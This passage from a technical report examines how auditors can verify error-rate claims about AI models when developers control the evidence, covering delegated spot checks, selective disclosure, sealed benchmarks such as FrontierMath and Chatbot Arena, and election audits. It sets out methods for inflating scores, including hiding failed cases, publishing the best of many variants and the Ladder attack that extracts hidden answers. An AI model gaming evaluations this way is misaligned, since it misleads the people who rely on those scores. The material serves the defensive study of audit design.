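The remedies so far all limit the company's choice of test cases, but the company is often best placed to supply those cases. The insurer knows which claims its model will face, holds the confidential records and can pay specialists to label them. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) adds that a model's owner gains from a favourable audit, so it is reasonable for the owner to bear the cost of the evidence.

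An auditor who avoids the company's data may draw a random sample from the wrong population. Coverage of the five kidney-disease models discussed earlier fell sharply on patients from a second dataset, so an auditor with only one dataset would have badly misjudged coverage on the other. A distrustful verifier therefore needs to know which parts of an audit can still be left to the prover.

### Letting the company score the cases

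To test a model on a case, someone has to obtain the case and someone has to score it, which means running the model and deciding whether its answer was right. Couteau and colleagues count these two steps separately.

In their setting, the company claims an error rate $\sigma$. The auditor should usually accept if the true rate is within $\varepsilon_c$ of the claim, and usually reject if it is more than $\varepsilon_f$ away. "Usually" means with probability at least two-thirds, which the parties can raise by repeating the test or enlarging the sample. Between the two limits either verdict is allowed, and the width of that zone is the gap $g = \varepsilon_f - \varepsilon_c$. The simplest protocol is a spot check:

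1. The company fixes its model.
2. The auditor draws about $1/g^2$ fresh cases from the population and sends them to the company.
3. The company scores all of them and returns the full list of scores.
4. The auditor rejects the claim if the error rate on the list is too far from $\sigma$.
5. The auditor picks about $1/g$ of the cases at random, scores them independently and rejects the claim if any score differs from the company's.

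Ignoring constant factors, the auditor draws 400 cases but scores only 20 when $g = 0.05$, and draws 10,000 but scores only 100 when $g = 0.01$.

Suppose the insurer claims an error rate of 5% when the true rate is 10%. A sample of 400 will contain about 40 errors, but the insurer has to report only about 20 to support its claim, so about 20 of its 400 scores must be false. If the auditor rescores 20 random cases, it has about a 65% chance of finding at least one false score. Rescoring 59 cases raises that chance above 95% and requires 59 expert judgements instead of 400.

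Delegation cannot reduce the number of fresh cases in the same way. The error rate measured on $n$ random cases has a standard deviation of up to $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, or 2.5 percentage points for $n = 400$, and a much smaller sample would make a five-point difference hard to detect. Couteau and colleagues prove that a company cannot help the auditor past this limit, even if it has far more data. Their proof compares a population where the company's claim is true with one where it is false, but where a dishonest company sends exactly the messages that an honest company would have sent in the first. Because the messages are the same, the auditor can tell the populations apart only by using its own cases, and it needs as many of them as it would working alone.

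The figure of 400 is an order-of-magnitude estimate, not a recommended sample size. If each kind of wrong verdict may occur 5% of the time, Couteau and colleagues' analysis of the protocol requires 14,023 cases for $g = 0.05$. Their lower bound, which covers error rates between 10% and 90%, proves only that the auditor needs at least 15 cases. A standard sample-size calculation gives about 290 cases to distinguish an error rate of 5% from 10%, and about 1,080 to distinguish 50% from 55%.

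The lower bound also has an exception that matters to the insurer. If the company claims no errors and the auditor accepts only a clean sample, about $\ln(1/\delta)/g$ cases are enough, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of passing a bad model. The 299 clean cases come from essentially this calculation. But delegation saves little here, because the auditor would have to rescore roughly as many cases as it drew. It saves most when the model makes a moderate number of errors and the auditor wants to measure their rate precisely.

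The analysis assumes that the company cannot change its model after seeing the cases, so the company should commit to the model first. If the model is secret, the company also has to prove that the model produced the outputs reported for the rescored cases. With these additions, the method covers many properties besides accuracy. For example, comparing approval rates between two groups takes four claims similar to error rates, two for each group. Small groups require more data because the auditor has to estimate their shares of the population more precisely.

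PAC verification, an older approach that Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues introduced in 2021, also lets an untrusted prover do most of the work. The prover tries to convince the verifier that a model is nearly as good as the best one in some class. In one version that Couteau and colleagues describe, the prover can ask for the label of any input, while the verifier has only random labelled examples, which it uses to check some of the prover's answers. The assurance is different because it is relative to the best model in the class. If the best decision tree of a given size gets 20% of claims wrong, one that gets 21% wrong could pass.

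Conformal certificates can also reduce the number of labels that need checking, since the threshold depends on the order of the scores and not on every label. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction under Partial Verification*, study tasks such as search, where the score for a question is the rank of the first acceptable passage. They stop checking passages once the remaining labels can no longer change the threshold. Across their main comparisons, this took 15% to 82% fewer checks than going through the questions one at a time and produced identical prediction sets.

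Yu and colleagues want to reduce labelling costs and do not consider a dishonest prover, but their result suggests a way to delegate work to the prover. In their example with five questions, checking everything takes 17 labels, their procedure takes nine, and the smallest set that settles the threshold has seven. A company that already knows all the labels could point the auditor to those seven. The auditor could then confirm the threshold without relying on the company's other ten labels, though the company might still have picked five easy questions.

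### Cases from a public generator

An auditor can avoid collecting many cases if a computer program can generate them. For example, a public program could turn a random string into an invented insurance claim. Anyone who runs it on the same string gets the same claim, so both parties can reproduce any claim in the population from its string. The auditor can specify a sample of 400 by sending a short seed. The company generates and scores all 400, and the auditor generates only the 20 it wants to check.

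The table gives the auditor's and the company's work for $g = 0.05$, again ignoring constants.

| Source of the cases | Auditor obtains | Auditor scores | Company scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real population, auditor works alone | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Real population, company helps | 400 | 20 | 400 |
| Public generator, company helps | 20 | 20 | 400 |

Many auditors can use the same generated sample. The parties first fix the model, the generator, the scoring rules and a method for turning a future public value into random strings. A lottery result or a randomness beacon then determines the sample, and the company runs its model on the sample once. Each auditor needs to rescore only about 20 cases, but must keep secret which cases it has chosen until the company has committed to its scores.

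One sample can also support several claims. For $k$ scoring rules fixed in advance, Couteau and colleagues need

$$m \ge \frac{8\ln(2k/\delta)}{g^2}$$

cases, where $\delta$ is the chance that the sample misrepresents any of the $k$ rates by more than $g/4$. With $g = \delta = 0.05$, that is 11,805 cases for one rule and 21,391 for 20 rules. The company can reuse the model's outputs for every rule, although a rule that requires human judgement still needs new judgements. Real cases are harder to share in this way, because every later auditor would have to trust whoever collected them.

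The drawback is that the certificate describes the model's error rate on invented claims. Let $\tau$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the generator and the real population give to any event. The real error rate can then differ from the certified one by up to $\tau$. If the certified rate is 1% and $\tau$ is 3%, the real rate could be as high as 4%.

Rates within small groups are much less secure. If a group makes up at least a share $\beta$ of the generated cases, its real error rate can differ from its generated one by up to

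$$\frac{2\tau}{\beta - \tau}.$$

If floods make up 5% of claims and $\tau$ is only 1%, this bound is 50 percentage points. Synthetic data also tend to represent rare cases poorly, which makes a small $\tau$ hard to justify.

The protocols give no way to measure $\tau$. Measuring it requires comparing the generator with real claims, possibly a large sample of them, and the insurer holds those claims. The insurer would also be the natural party to build the generator, since it knows the business. A generator that seldom produces difficult claims would inflate the result in the same way as deleting them from a file. Public randomness prevents the insurer from choosing among the generator's outputs, but not from designing the generator to suit its model.

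### When the two parties label differently

The spot check rejects a company as soon as one of its scores differs from the auditor's. Honest experts also disagree, so this rule would fail many honest companies. Couteau and colleagues therefore allow the two parties to use different scoring rules, both fixed in advance. The scores may differ by any amount on a share $\rho$ of the population and by at most $\gamma$ on the rest, which limits the average disagreement to

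$$\kappa = \rho + (1-\rho)\gamma.$$

For right-or-wrong scores with $\gamma = 0$, $\kappa$ is simply the largest share of cases on which the two may disagree.

Disagreement reduces the usable gap from both sides. An honest company's error rate can look worse by up to $\kappa$ when the auditor scores the cases, and a dishonest company's can look better by the same amount. What remains is

$$\eta = g - 2\kappa.$$

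The auditor now needs about $1/\eta^2$ cases and scores about $g/\eta^2$ of them. For $g = 0.05$, without constants, this gives:

| Disagreement $\kappa$ | Usable gap $\eta$ | Auditor draws | Auditor scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 400 | 20 |
| 0.5% | 4% | 625 | 31 |
| 1% | 3% | 1,111 | 56 |
| 2% | 1% | 10,000 | 500 |
| 2.5% | 0 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

Two experts who disagree on one claim in 40 thus use up the whole five-point gap. In a stricter audit, with a gap of one point, the parties must agree on more than 99.5% of claims.

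The protocol replaces the full list of scores with a series of questions. The company reports the total number of errors in the sample, then the totals for each half. The auditor, who has secretly chosen one case, takes the half that contains it, asks for the totals of that half's two halves, and continues down to the single case. The totals must add up at every step, so a company that understates the overall count has to give a false score somewhere. The auditor repeats this many times and accepts if at most a share $g/2$ of the final scores (2.5% in this example) disagree with its own.

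A pass certifies the error rate only according to the company's labels. The protocol also assumes the limit on disagreement without testing it. If the insurer's staff routinely treat doubtful refusals as correct, the auditor needs other evidence of how often an independent expert would object. Without such a limit, the auditor can still label the whole sample itself, at full cost.

### Counting hidden cases as failures

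So far the auditor or a generator has supplied the cases, but sometimes the company supplies a selected file. The auditor can still use it if they know how large the original sample was. Suppose someone drew 400 claims at random from the population, and the company shows 299 of them, all decided correctly. The auditor can count the other 101 as failures. With 101 failures in 400 cases, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure rate is about 29%, at 95% confidence.

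This bound holds however the company chose the 299 cases. At most 101 of the 400 can be failures, and the Clopper–Pearson bound rises with the number of failures, so assuming 101 failures can only make the result more cautious. The table shows the bound for 299 clean cases from samples of different sizes.

| Cases originally drawn | Cases hidden | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |
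| 301 | 2 | 2.1% |
| 315 | 16 | 7.6% |
| 400 | 101 | 29% |
| 600 | 301 | 54% |
| 3,000 | 2,701 | 91% |

The insurer that deleted 16 errors from a file of 315 gains nothing under this rule, because the bound on its complete file is also 7.6%. An honest company that loses 16 records gets the same bound, so it has a strong reason to avoid losing records.

A similar rule works for conformal certificates. The auditor gives every hidden calibration case an infinitely high score. If 299 of 400 scores are visible, the largest visible score guarantees coverage of only 299/401, or 74.6%. To promise 90%, the company needs the 361st smallest score, which is one of the hidden ones, so the prediction sets must include every possible answer.

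Both calculations require the auditor to know how many cases there were. The auditor could know this from drawing the sample itself, or from a count supplied by the laboratory that labelled the cases. The company's own count is not enough, because a company willing to hide 101 claims could also say it drew only 299.

### Reading silence as bad news

Economists reached a similar rule by asking how a sensible buyer would respond when a seller withholds data. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a seller with $N$ pieces of data about a product. The seller can withhold any of them but cannot lie, and earns more when the buyer buys more. If the buyer can tell that something has been withheld, the buyer assumes the worst about it, so the seller does best by disclosing everything relevant to the purchase.

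In Milgrom's proof, a seller can always reveal everything, so any other report it chooses must make the product look at least as good as full disclosure would. In equilibrium, the buyer understands the seller's strategy, so the buyer's estimates are right on average. Since no product looks worse than under full disclosure and the average is the same, no product looks better either.

This argument works only if the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Milgrom suggests modelling a seller whose $N$ is random and impossible to check, but leaves that case open. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, the seller's test is sometimes inconclusive, and the buyer can't tell when. A seller who knows that the product is poor now stays silent, and the buyer overrates the product because the seller might simply have no result. An insurer that says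 its audit file is "not yet complete" could benefit in the same way.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to examine only $k$ of the $N$ items. The seller shows the best $k$, and the buyer concludes that the items not shown are no better than the worst one shown. That conclusion can be useful when items are graded on a scale. If the worst of ten exam answers shown scored 62, the answers not shown scored 62 or less. But if all 299 claims shown are marked "correct", the auditor learns nothing about the others, because no claim can be better than correct.

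A company that hides errors may also leave some in so that the file looks honest. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) finds that the sender's best strategy is roughly to claim a possibly inflated state of the world and show enough data to match what that state would produce. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 labelled claims and decided 500 of them wrongly. It can publish all 9,500 correct decisions and 96 of the wrong ones. The file then shows an error rate of 1.0% and supports an upper bound of about 1.2%. An auditor who knows that there were 10,000 claims counts the 404 missing ones as failures and gets a bound of 5.4%.

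The same paper notes that extra data help the sender strategically, regardless of how informative they are. Companies might therefore collect more than they need when data are cheap, just to have more to choose from.

### When chosen data inform more than random data

Selected data can still be informative. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares an examiner who asks questions at random with one who lets the candidate pick the best answers from a larger set. Each observation is the candidate's true ability plus random noise. In the simplest case, the examiner sees either one random observation or the highest of $k$, and knows which it is.

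The highest observation tends to be biased upward, but a verifier who knows $k$ and the distribution of the noise can correct for that. The remaining error comes from how much the highest observation varies. The standard deviations below illustrate the three main cases.

| Noise distribution | One random observation | Highest of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Gumbel | 1.28 | 1.28 |
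| Exponential | 1.00 | 1.24 |

Normal noise has a thin upper tail, so the best of ten observations falls within a narrow range, and the examiner learns more about ability from it than from a random observation. Exponential noise has a thicker tail, and the examiner learns less from the best observation than from a random one. With Gumbel noise, which follows a distribution from the study of extreme values, selection shifts the observation upwards but leaves its spread unchanged. As $k$ grows without limit, an examiner facing normal noise learns the candidate's ability exactly.

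Even with normal noise, the effect on the examiner depends on how the company selects observations. Di Tillio and colleagues find that showing the highest observations helps the examiner, while truncation (showing only observations beyond a cut-off) hurts the examiner. An insurer that removes every claim above some level of difficulty is closer to truncation.

The favourable result is of little use to someone checking a statistical certificate, because it assumes continuous measurements, a known pool size in the basic comparison, and noise whose distribution the examiner knows. Binomial and conformal certificates do not require these assumptions.

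Pass-or-fail data show the problem clearly. If the company may choose 299 cases from a pool of $N$, a clean file appears whenever the model gets at least 299 of the $N$ right. For a model with error rate $p$, the chance of this is

$$\Pr\big[\text{Binomial}(N,\, 1-p) \ge 299\big].$$

If the prover can choose 299 cases from a pool of 400, it can almost always assemble an error-free file for a model that is wrong 1% of the time, and it can do so more than 99% of the time for a model that is wrong 20% of the time. An error-free file should therefore hardly change the auditor's opinion about which model it faces. If the 299 cases were chosen at random, the worse model would get them all right about once in $10^{29}$ attempts.

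A larger pool makes the file even less informative, because for any error rate below 100%, the probability that the prover can assemble a clean file approaches 1 as $N$ grows. If the auditor doesn't know $N$ and can't limit it, the clean file rules out only a model that is always wrong. Even a credible labelling cap of 10,000 cases helps little, since it leaves an upper bound of about 97% on the error rate.

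A verifier may still be able to make weak claims unprofitable. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) studies a regulator who sets the standard of evidence for a drug company that knows more about its drug and pays for its own trial. A company with a worthless drug will not run the trial if its chance of passing by luck, multiplied by the value of approval, is less than the trial's cost. If an audit costs the insurer $300,000 and a certificate is worth $10 million, that chance must be below 3%. For a 1% error limit, this raises the number of clean cases required from 299 to 349.

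The calculation works only if every attempt costs the full $300,000. No practical threshold would deter an insurer that can search its own file for a clean subset at almost no cost.

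## Sealed test sets in AI benchmarks

A sealed test set is a collection of test items that a benchmark's owner keeps secret from developers so that they can't search it. The owner writes or commissions the items, runs each model on them and publishes the score. Developers normally see a few public examples of the format.

Sealed test sets use secrecy to stop a developer from fitting a model to the test, while commit-then-sample uses the order of the steps. Because the items are secret, they can be older than the model, and one set can test many models. Public items don't have this protection. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* by Truong, Wang and colleagues cites a test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and none of ten recent ones.

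A verifier can rely on a score on a sealed test set only if the items stay secret, its owner is independent of the developers, repeated testing doesn't reveal the answers, and the items are correct even though outsiders can't inspect them. Well-known benchmarks have had trouble meeting each of these conditions.

### What a test run gives away

ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests, divides its tasks into public, semi-private and private sets. Anyone can download the public tasks. ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private set and uses the private set to decide its prize competition. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists 120 tasks in each of ARC-AGI-2's semi-private and private sets.

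Commercial models run on their developers' servers, so ARC Prize has to send the semi-private tasks there. It requires every developer to agree to retain no data, but acknowledges that some tasks may leak over time. Truong and colleagues note that a developer can store the whole test item each time its model is called, whereas people who sit an exam remember little of it. The benchmark's owner has to trust developers to delete the tasks, because no commitment scheme can prove that a copy no longer exists.

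For the private set, contestants submit code that runs without internet access, so the tasks never leave the test environment. In 2025, ARC Prize also required contestants to share their solutions before seeing their final scores. But these rules exclude models that run only on a developer's servers, so the best-protected set can't be used to test most of the leading commercial models.

Leaked items lower the measured error rate, just as planted easy cases do. If a developer has kept a share $\lambda$ of the items and its model now answers them all correctly, a true error rate of $p$ is measured as $(1-\lambda)p$. With 12 of 120 tasks leaked, a model that would otherwise solve 40% of the tasks scores 46%.

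ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing scores on public and semi-private tasks. Where the public tasks are easier, a shrinking gap can mean that semi-private tasks have leaked. For outside submissions, it accepts a difference of up to 10 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 3 points on ARC-AGI-2. The 3-point limit is tight because, if the 120 tasks were independent draws, chance alone would move the score of a model that solves half of them by more than three points about half the time. The comparison therefore can't reliably distinguish a leak of a dozen tasks from chance. ARC Prize's other defence is to release a new version roughly every year.

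Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes, has no fixed test items to seal. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. But developers that serve their own models receive every prompt sent to those models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the Arena's data. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70% raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena, which operates the Arena, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items with a language model as judge. The experiment shows that training on some prompts can help a model on similar ones, but it doesn't measure the gain in the Arena itself.

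### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians and has mostly kept unpublished. In early 2025, Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. OpenAI also had access to the problems and their solutions. Epoch had needed permission from OpenAI to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about these arrangements.

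In a statement in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the FrontierMath material. Epoch also planned a holdout of 50 problems, with OpenAI receiving the questions but not the solutions. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer called the messaging about this holdout muddled and wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen.

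Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives a full count from 2026, made before Epoch corrected the benchmark that June. The benchmark's hardest problems are in Tier 4.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 290 | 48 |
| Problems OpenAI could see | 290 | 28 |
| Solutions OpenAI could see | 237 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro's score where OpenAI had the solution | 52% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro's score on the rest | 42% | 55% |

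For 53 problems in the lower tiers, Epoch withheld only the solutions. A company that has the questions can pay a mathematician to solve them, so these problems were only partly sealed. In Tier 4, Epoch withheld both the questions and the solutions for 20 problems.

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, its models should do better on the problems whose solutions it had. GPT-5.4 Pro did better on those problems in the lower tiers but worse on them in Tier 4, and Epoch AI reports that neither difference was statistically significant. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* notes that five of them were among the 20 withheld. These results give no sign that OpenAI trained on the solutions, but they can't rule out a modest advantage, because with 53 withheld solutions a gap must be about 15 points to be significant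 in a standard test.

The June 2026 version of FrontierMath has 338 problems, 12 of them public. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* still lists OpenAI as the benchmark's funder, with exclusive access to a subset of the problems. Under the terms Epoch AI described in 2025, it may test any developer's model on the commissioned problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. An outside auditor would therefore need OpenAI's consent to inspect problems used to test OpenAI's own models. ARC Prize also takes donations from AI developers, but its policy denies sponsors any privileged access to the semi-private and private sets.

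### Testing many versions and publishing one

An independent owner that keeps its test data secret can still publish an inflated score if developers test several models and show only the best result. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let developers do this. From January to March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4, they counted 27 unreleased models from Meta and 10 from Google in the main Arena. Including the separate leaderboard for vision models, Meta had 43. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete in the Arena.

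They also submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

LMArena replied that the confidence intervals for the identical models overlap, so the difference is noise. That is true, but a developer who can choose between two noisy scores will publish the higher one, even if it is higher only by chance. LMArena also said that any developer may test unreleased models, as far as LMArena's capacity allows, under a policy that has been public since March 2024.

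The two sides disagree most about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated it and report about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena objects in its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the result depends entirely on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. LMArena's own simulation, with 50 identical models and 3,000 votes, produced a gain of about 11 points.

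A rough calculation supports the smaller figure as the gain from luck alone. When models are evenly matched, a score from $n$ votes has a standard error of about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points. The best of 27 identical models typically scores two standard errors too high, which is 22 points after 1,000 votes and 13 after 3,000. Any further gain must come from real differences between variants. Picking a truly better variant doesn't make its score false, but it gives an advantage to developers who can test more variants.

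Under the policy LMArena published in September 2025, developers may still test several unreleased variants and withdraw them. A model tested this way has a preliminary score until it receives enough votes after its release. Those votes are equivalent to a sample drawn after the commitment, so they have no selection effect. But if the old votes stay in the average, part of their selection effect remains. A 13-point gain from selection on 3,000 votes would still be about 8 points after another 2,000.

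Fresh votes also don't show how many variants the developer discarded. Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every result permanently and limit each developer to, say, three variants at a time. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the operators' reply didn't address this point, because the unpublished scores would help outsiders judge how well each company builds models.

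### How scores reveal the answers

Suppose a sealed set has $n = 1{,}000$ yes-or-no items and the owner reports the accuracy of every model submitted. If the developer fixed all $k$ models in advance, then with probability at least $1-\beta$, every reported accuracy is within $\sqrt{\ln(2k/\beta)/(2n)}$ of the true accuracy. Wang's deduction for choosing among filters has the same formula. With $\beta = 0.05$, the margin is 6.4 percentage points for 100 models and only 7.3 for 1,000.

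A developer who chooses each model after seeing earlier scores can easily beat this margin. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack of this kind. In a simple version, the developer submits 100 models, each with random but fixed answers to the items. By luck, some score slightly above 50% and others slightly below. The developer reverses the answers of the low scorers, then takes the majority answer of all 100 models on each item. The combined model scores about 60% on the sealed set, or about 79% if the developer starts with 1,000 random models, but it is right only half the time on fresh items. The developer never needs to see an item, because the scores reveal enough about the answers.

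The margin fails because the earlier scores make the final model depend on the sealed sample. A valid margin has to cover every model the developer might have submitted after any possible series of scores. Each score can take 1,001 values, so there are $1{,}001^{100}$ possible series of 100 scores. Substituting that number for $k$ in the formula gives a margin of 59 points, which makes the bound useless.

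Two methods from 2015 keep the set usable for longer by limiting what the scores reveal. In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork and colleagues place a program between the analyst and the held-out data. For every question, such as the accuracy of a new model, the program compares the answer on a training set with the answer on the held-out set. If the two are close, it returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out cases. If they differ, it returns the held-out answer with some random noise and charges the question to a budget of $B$. Answering $k$ questions to within $\tau$ then takes roughly

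$$n \approx \frac{\sqrt{B}\,\ln k}{\tau^2}$$

held-out cases, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors. Questions on which the analyst has not overfitted are therefore cheap, and the others use up the budget.

Dwork and colleagues tested the method on random labels, which no model can predict. When an analyst used an ordinary held-out set to help choose 500 of 10,000 meaningless variables, the resulting classifier appeared 63% accurate on that set. With their method, the measured accuracy stayed close to the true 50%.

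Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler and suits a public ranking. The owner reports a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by at least a fixed step, and otherwise repeats the old one. Scores can then change only a limited number of times, which greatly reduces the number of possible series. With a suitable step, the error in the best score so far is at most of order

$$\left(\frac{\ln(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

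Halving this error takes about eight times as many items, compared with four times for models fixed in advance. Ignoring constants, 1,000 items and 1,000 submissions give an error of 24 percentage points, so the guarantee is weak for benchmarks of a few hundred items.

A binomial certificate can do better because the auditor only has to report pass or fail. If testing stops at the first pass, the developer submits a new model only after all earlier ones have failed, so the sequence of models is fixed in advance. The formula for the best of $m$ draws then applies, and 597 clean cases are enough for 20 attempts at a 1% limit.

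An insurer that updates its model every week needs a separate verdict on each version, and 52 verdicts allow about $2^{52}$ different models. To cover all of them, the auditor needs 3,885 claims with no model errors, compared with more than 15,000 if every version gets a fresh sample. The insurer must never see the claims, and only a model with an error rate far below 1% would handle them all without a mistake. The auditor could tolerate some errors, but would then need a larger set.

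These are worst-case results, and ordinary use has been much less harmful. In 2019, Roelofs and colleagues examined more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a site where contestants submit predictions and see their score on one part of the hidden data. The organisers use another part only once, for the final ranking. The two sets of scores mostly agreed, and the study found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

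However, Kaggle contestants had no reason to overfit, since doing so could only lower their final ranking. A prover who earns a certificate from the reused set has an incentive to overfit to it, so the Kaggle result offers a verifier limited reassurance.

### Errors in items that outsiders can't see

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI released a new version on 12 June that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. By then, the benchmark had been in use for about a year and a half.

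OpenAI audited two widely used programming benchmarks in the same year. In both, a model has to change the code of an existing software project, and automated tests check whether the change works. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems that experts selected from 1,699 to exclude faulty ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that one of its models did not consistently solve. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the review found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Most often, the automated tests required details missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name.

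That percentage applies only to the difficult problems that OpenAI chose to review. It amounts to 82 problems, or at least 16% of the full set. Reviewing only the model's failures tends to find tests that reject good answers and miss tests that accept bad ones.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. The audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, screened all 731 public tasks and examined 286 closely. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and engineers reviewing separately found 249.

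| Test set | Public or sealed | Share found faulty |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Sealed, apart from 12 public problems | 42% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Public | 59.4% of the 138 reviewed, at least 16% of all 500 |
| SWE-bench Pro (731 tasks) | Public | 27.4% or 34.1%, depending on the reviewers |

Sealed and public sets both had many faulty items, so secrecy doesn't seem to be the main cause, but it does affect who can find the errors. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, judged 15% to 24% of that benchmark's cases unsolvable. No outsider could have audited FrontierMath in the same way. Epoch could still have opened a random sample of the committed problems, as in NoCherry. A sample of ten would have included at least one faulty problem with probability above 99%, although an expert might have needed hours to recognise it.

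Public test sets have the opposite weakness, because developers' models may have learned the answers. OpenAI got three models, one of its own and one each from Anthropic and Google, to reproduce details of some SWE-bench Verified problems or their solutions from memory. Models that know a solution can also pass tests that an ordinary correct answer would fail.

This may help to explain the scores on SWE-bench Pro, where the best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. About 23% to 25% of the tasks are broken and have a main fault other than lenient tests. A model that failed all of those tasks could score at most 77%. The best models must therefore have passed some of them, either by guessing or remembering the hidden requirements or because the fault did not affect their answer.

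*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes PeerBench, a community-run platform that would test models on sealed items under supervision, continually add new items, and publish old ones after use. Outsiders could then find errors in the published items, and a developer would gain little by keeping copies of items about to be retired. Users would still have to trust whoever supervises the tests. The platform would also have to keep old and new items equally difficult, the same problem that complicates comparisons with rebuilt test sets.

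Another approach is to ask questions nobody has yet answered. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a computer can check. The problems can be public because there are no answers to leak.

### What a score on a sealed set certifies

Suppose a sealed set meets all four conditions, and a committed model answers all 299 items correctly. The usual 1.0% bound applies only to a population from which someone drew the items at random. If experts wrote the 299 questions themselves, there is no such population. The score is then reliable for those 299 questions, but its confidence level has no meaning.

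The same limit applies when a larger list exists but the owner picks from it by hand. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests AI systems on 68 unsolved problems that Bloom selected from 652 for their mathematical interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%). If the 68 had been a random sample, we could say with 95% confidence that the system could solve at most about 9% of the full list under the same conditions. Because Bloom chose harder and more interesting problems, the result doesn't support any such upper bound, and the system might solve a larger share of the rest.

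A benchmark's owner can create a proper population by writing a large bank of items and drawing the test from it at random. The certificate then covers the bank. To extend it to real use, a verifier would need to know how far the bank differs from the cases the model will be used on, as measured by the same distance $\tau$ that limited the error for computer-generated claims. This distance is 1 between a bank of mathematics problems and a year of insurance claims, so the model could have any error rate on the insurance claims.

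Scores on hand-picked items can still support comparisons. If models answer the same sealed items under the same conditions, their scores show which did better on those items and whether later models have improved on them. A customer choosing between two products may need little more, provided the items resemble the intended use. But a regulator deciding whether a model wrongly refuses more than 1% of claims needs its error rate on real claims, so the sealed items would have to be drawn at random from those claims by someone with access to all of them.

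## Escrowed data and auditor-drawn samples in regulated fields

In election and financial audits, the county or company being audited keeps the records, and law or professional rules determine who chooses which ones to examine.

### How Colorado audits an election

After an election, a county claims that it has identified the right winner from its machine count of the paper ballots. A risk-limiting audit tests this claim on a random sample of the ballots. Lindeman and Stark (2012) define the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit stops short of a full hand count when the reported winner actually lost.

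Colorado has run statewide audits of this kind since 2017. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) sets out the steps:

1. At least 32 days before election day, the state publishes the risk limit. For audits that check the machine's reading of individual ballots, it may not exceed 5% in statewide contests.
2. By the Friday after election day, the Secretary of State chooses the contests to audit.
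3. On the tenth day, each county finishes its count. It uploads a ballot manifest (a list of every batch, its size and its storage container) and the machine's reading of each ballot, with a hash of each file.
4. On the thirteenth day, members of the public take turns rolling a ten-sided die at a public meeting. The digits, at least 20 of them, seed a public program that picks the ballots.
5. Auditors from different parties retrieve those ballots, or watch county staff do so, and record the voters' marks. The state compares them with the machine's readings.
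6. If the results do not meet the risk limit, the state draws more ballots, if necessary until the county has counted everything by hand.

Each county therefore commits to its list three days before anyone can know the seed. Karamuk and colleagues describe one mode of their protocol as the same pattern with a beacon in place of dice. According to Verified Voting's summary of the state's law, counties must correct their preliminary results for any discrepancies if the Secretary of State directs them to.

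### How many ballots an audit needs

Let $m$ be the reported lead divided by the number of ballots cast. If the reported winner really tied or lost, the machine must have overstated the lead by at least $m$ votes per ballot. One misread ballot can overstate it by at most two votes, when a vote for the loser counts for the winner. The machine must therefore have misread at least a share $m/2$ of the ballots, and a random sample of $n$ ballots misses all of these with probability at most

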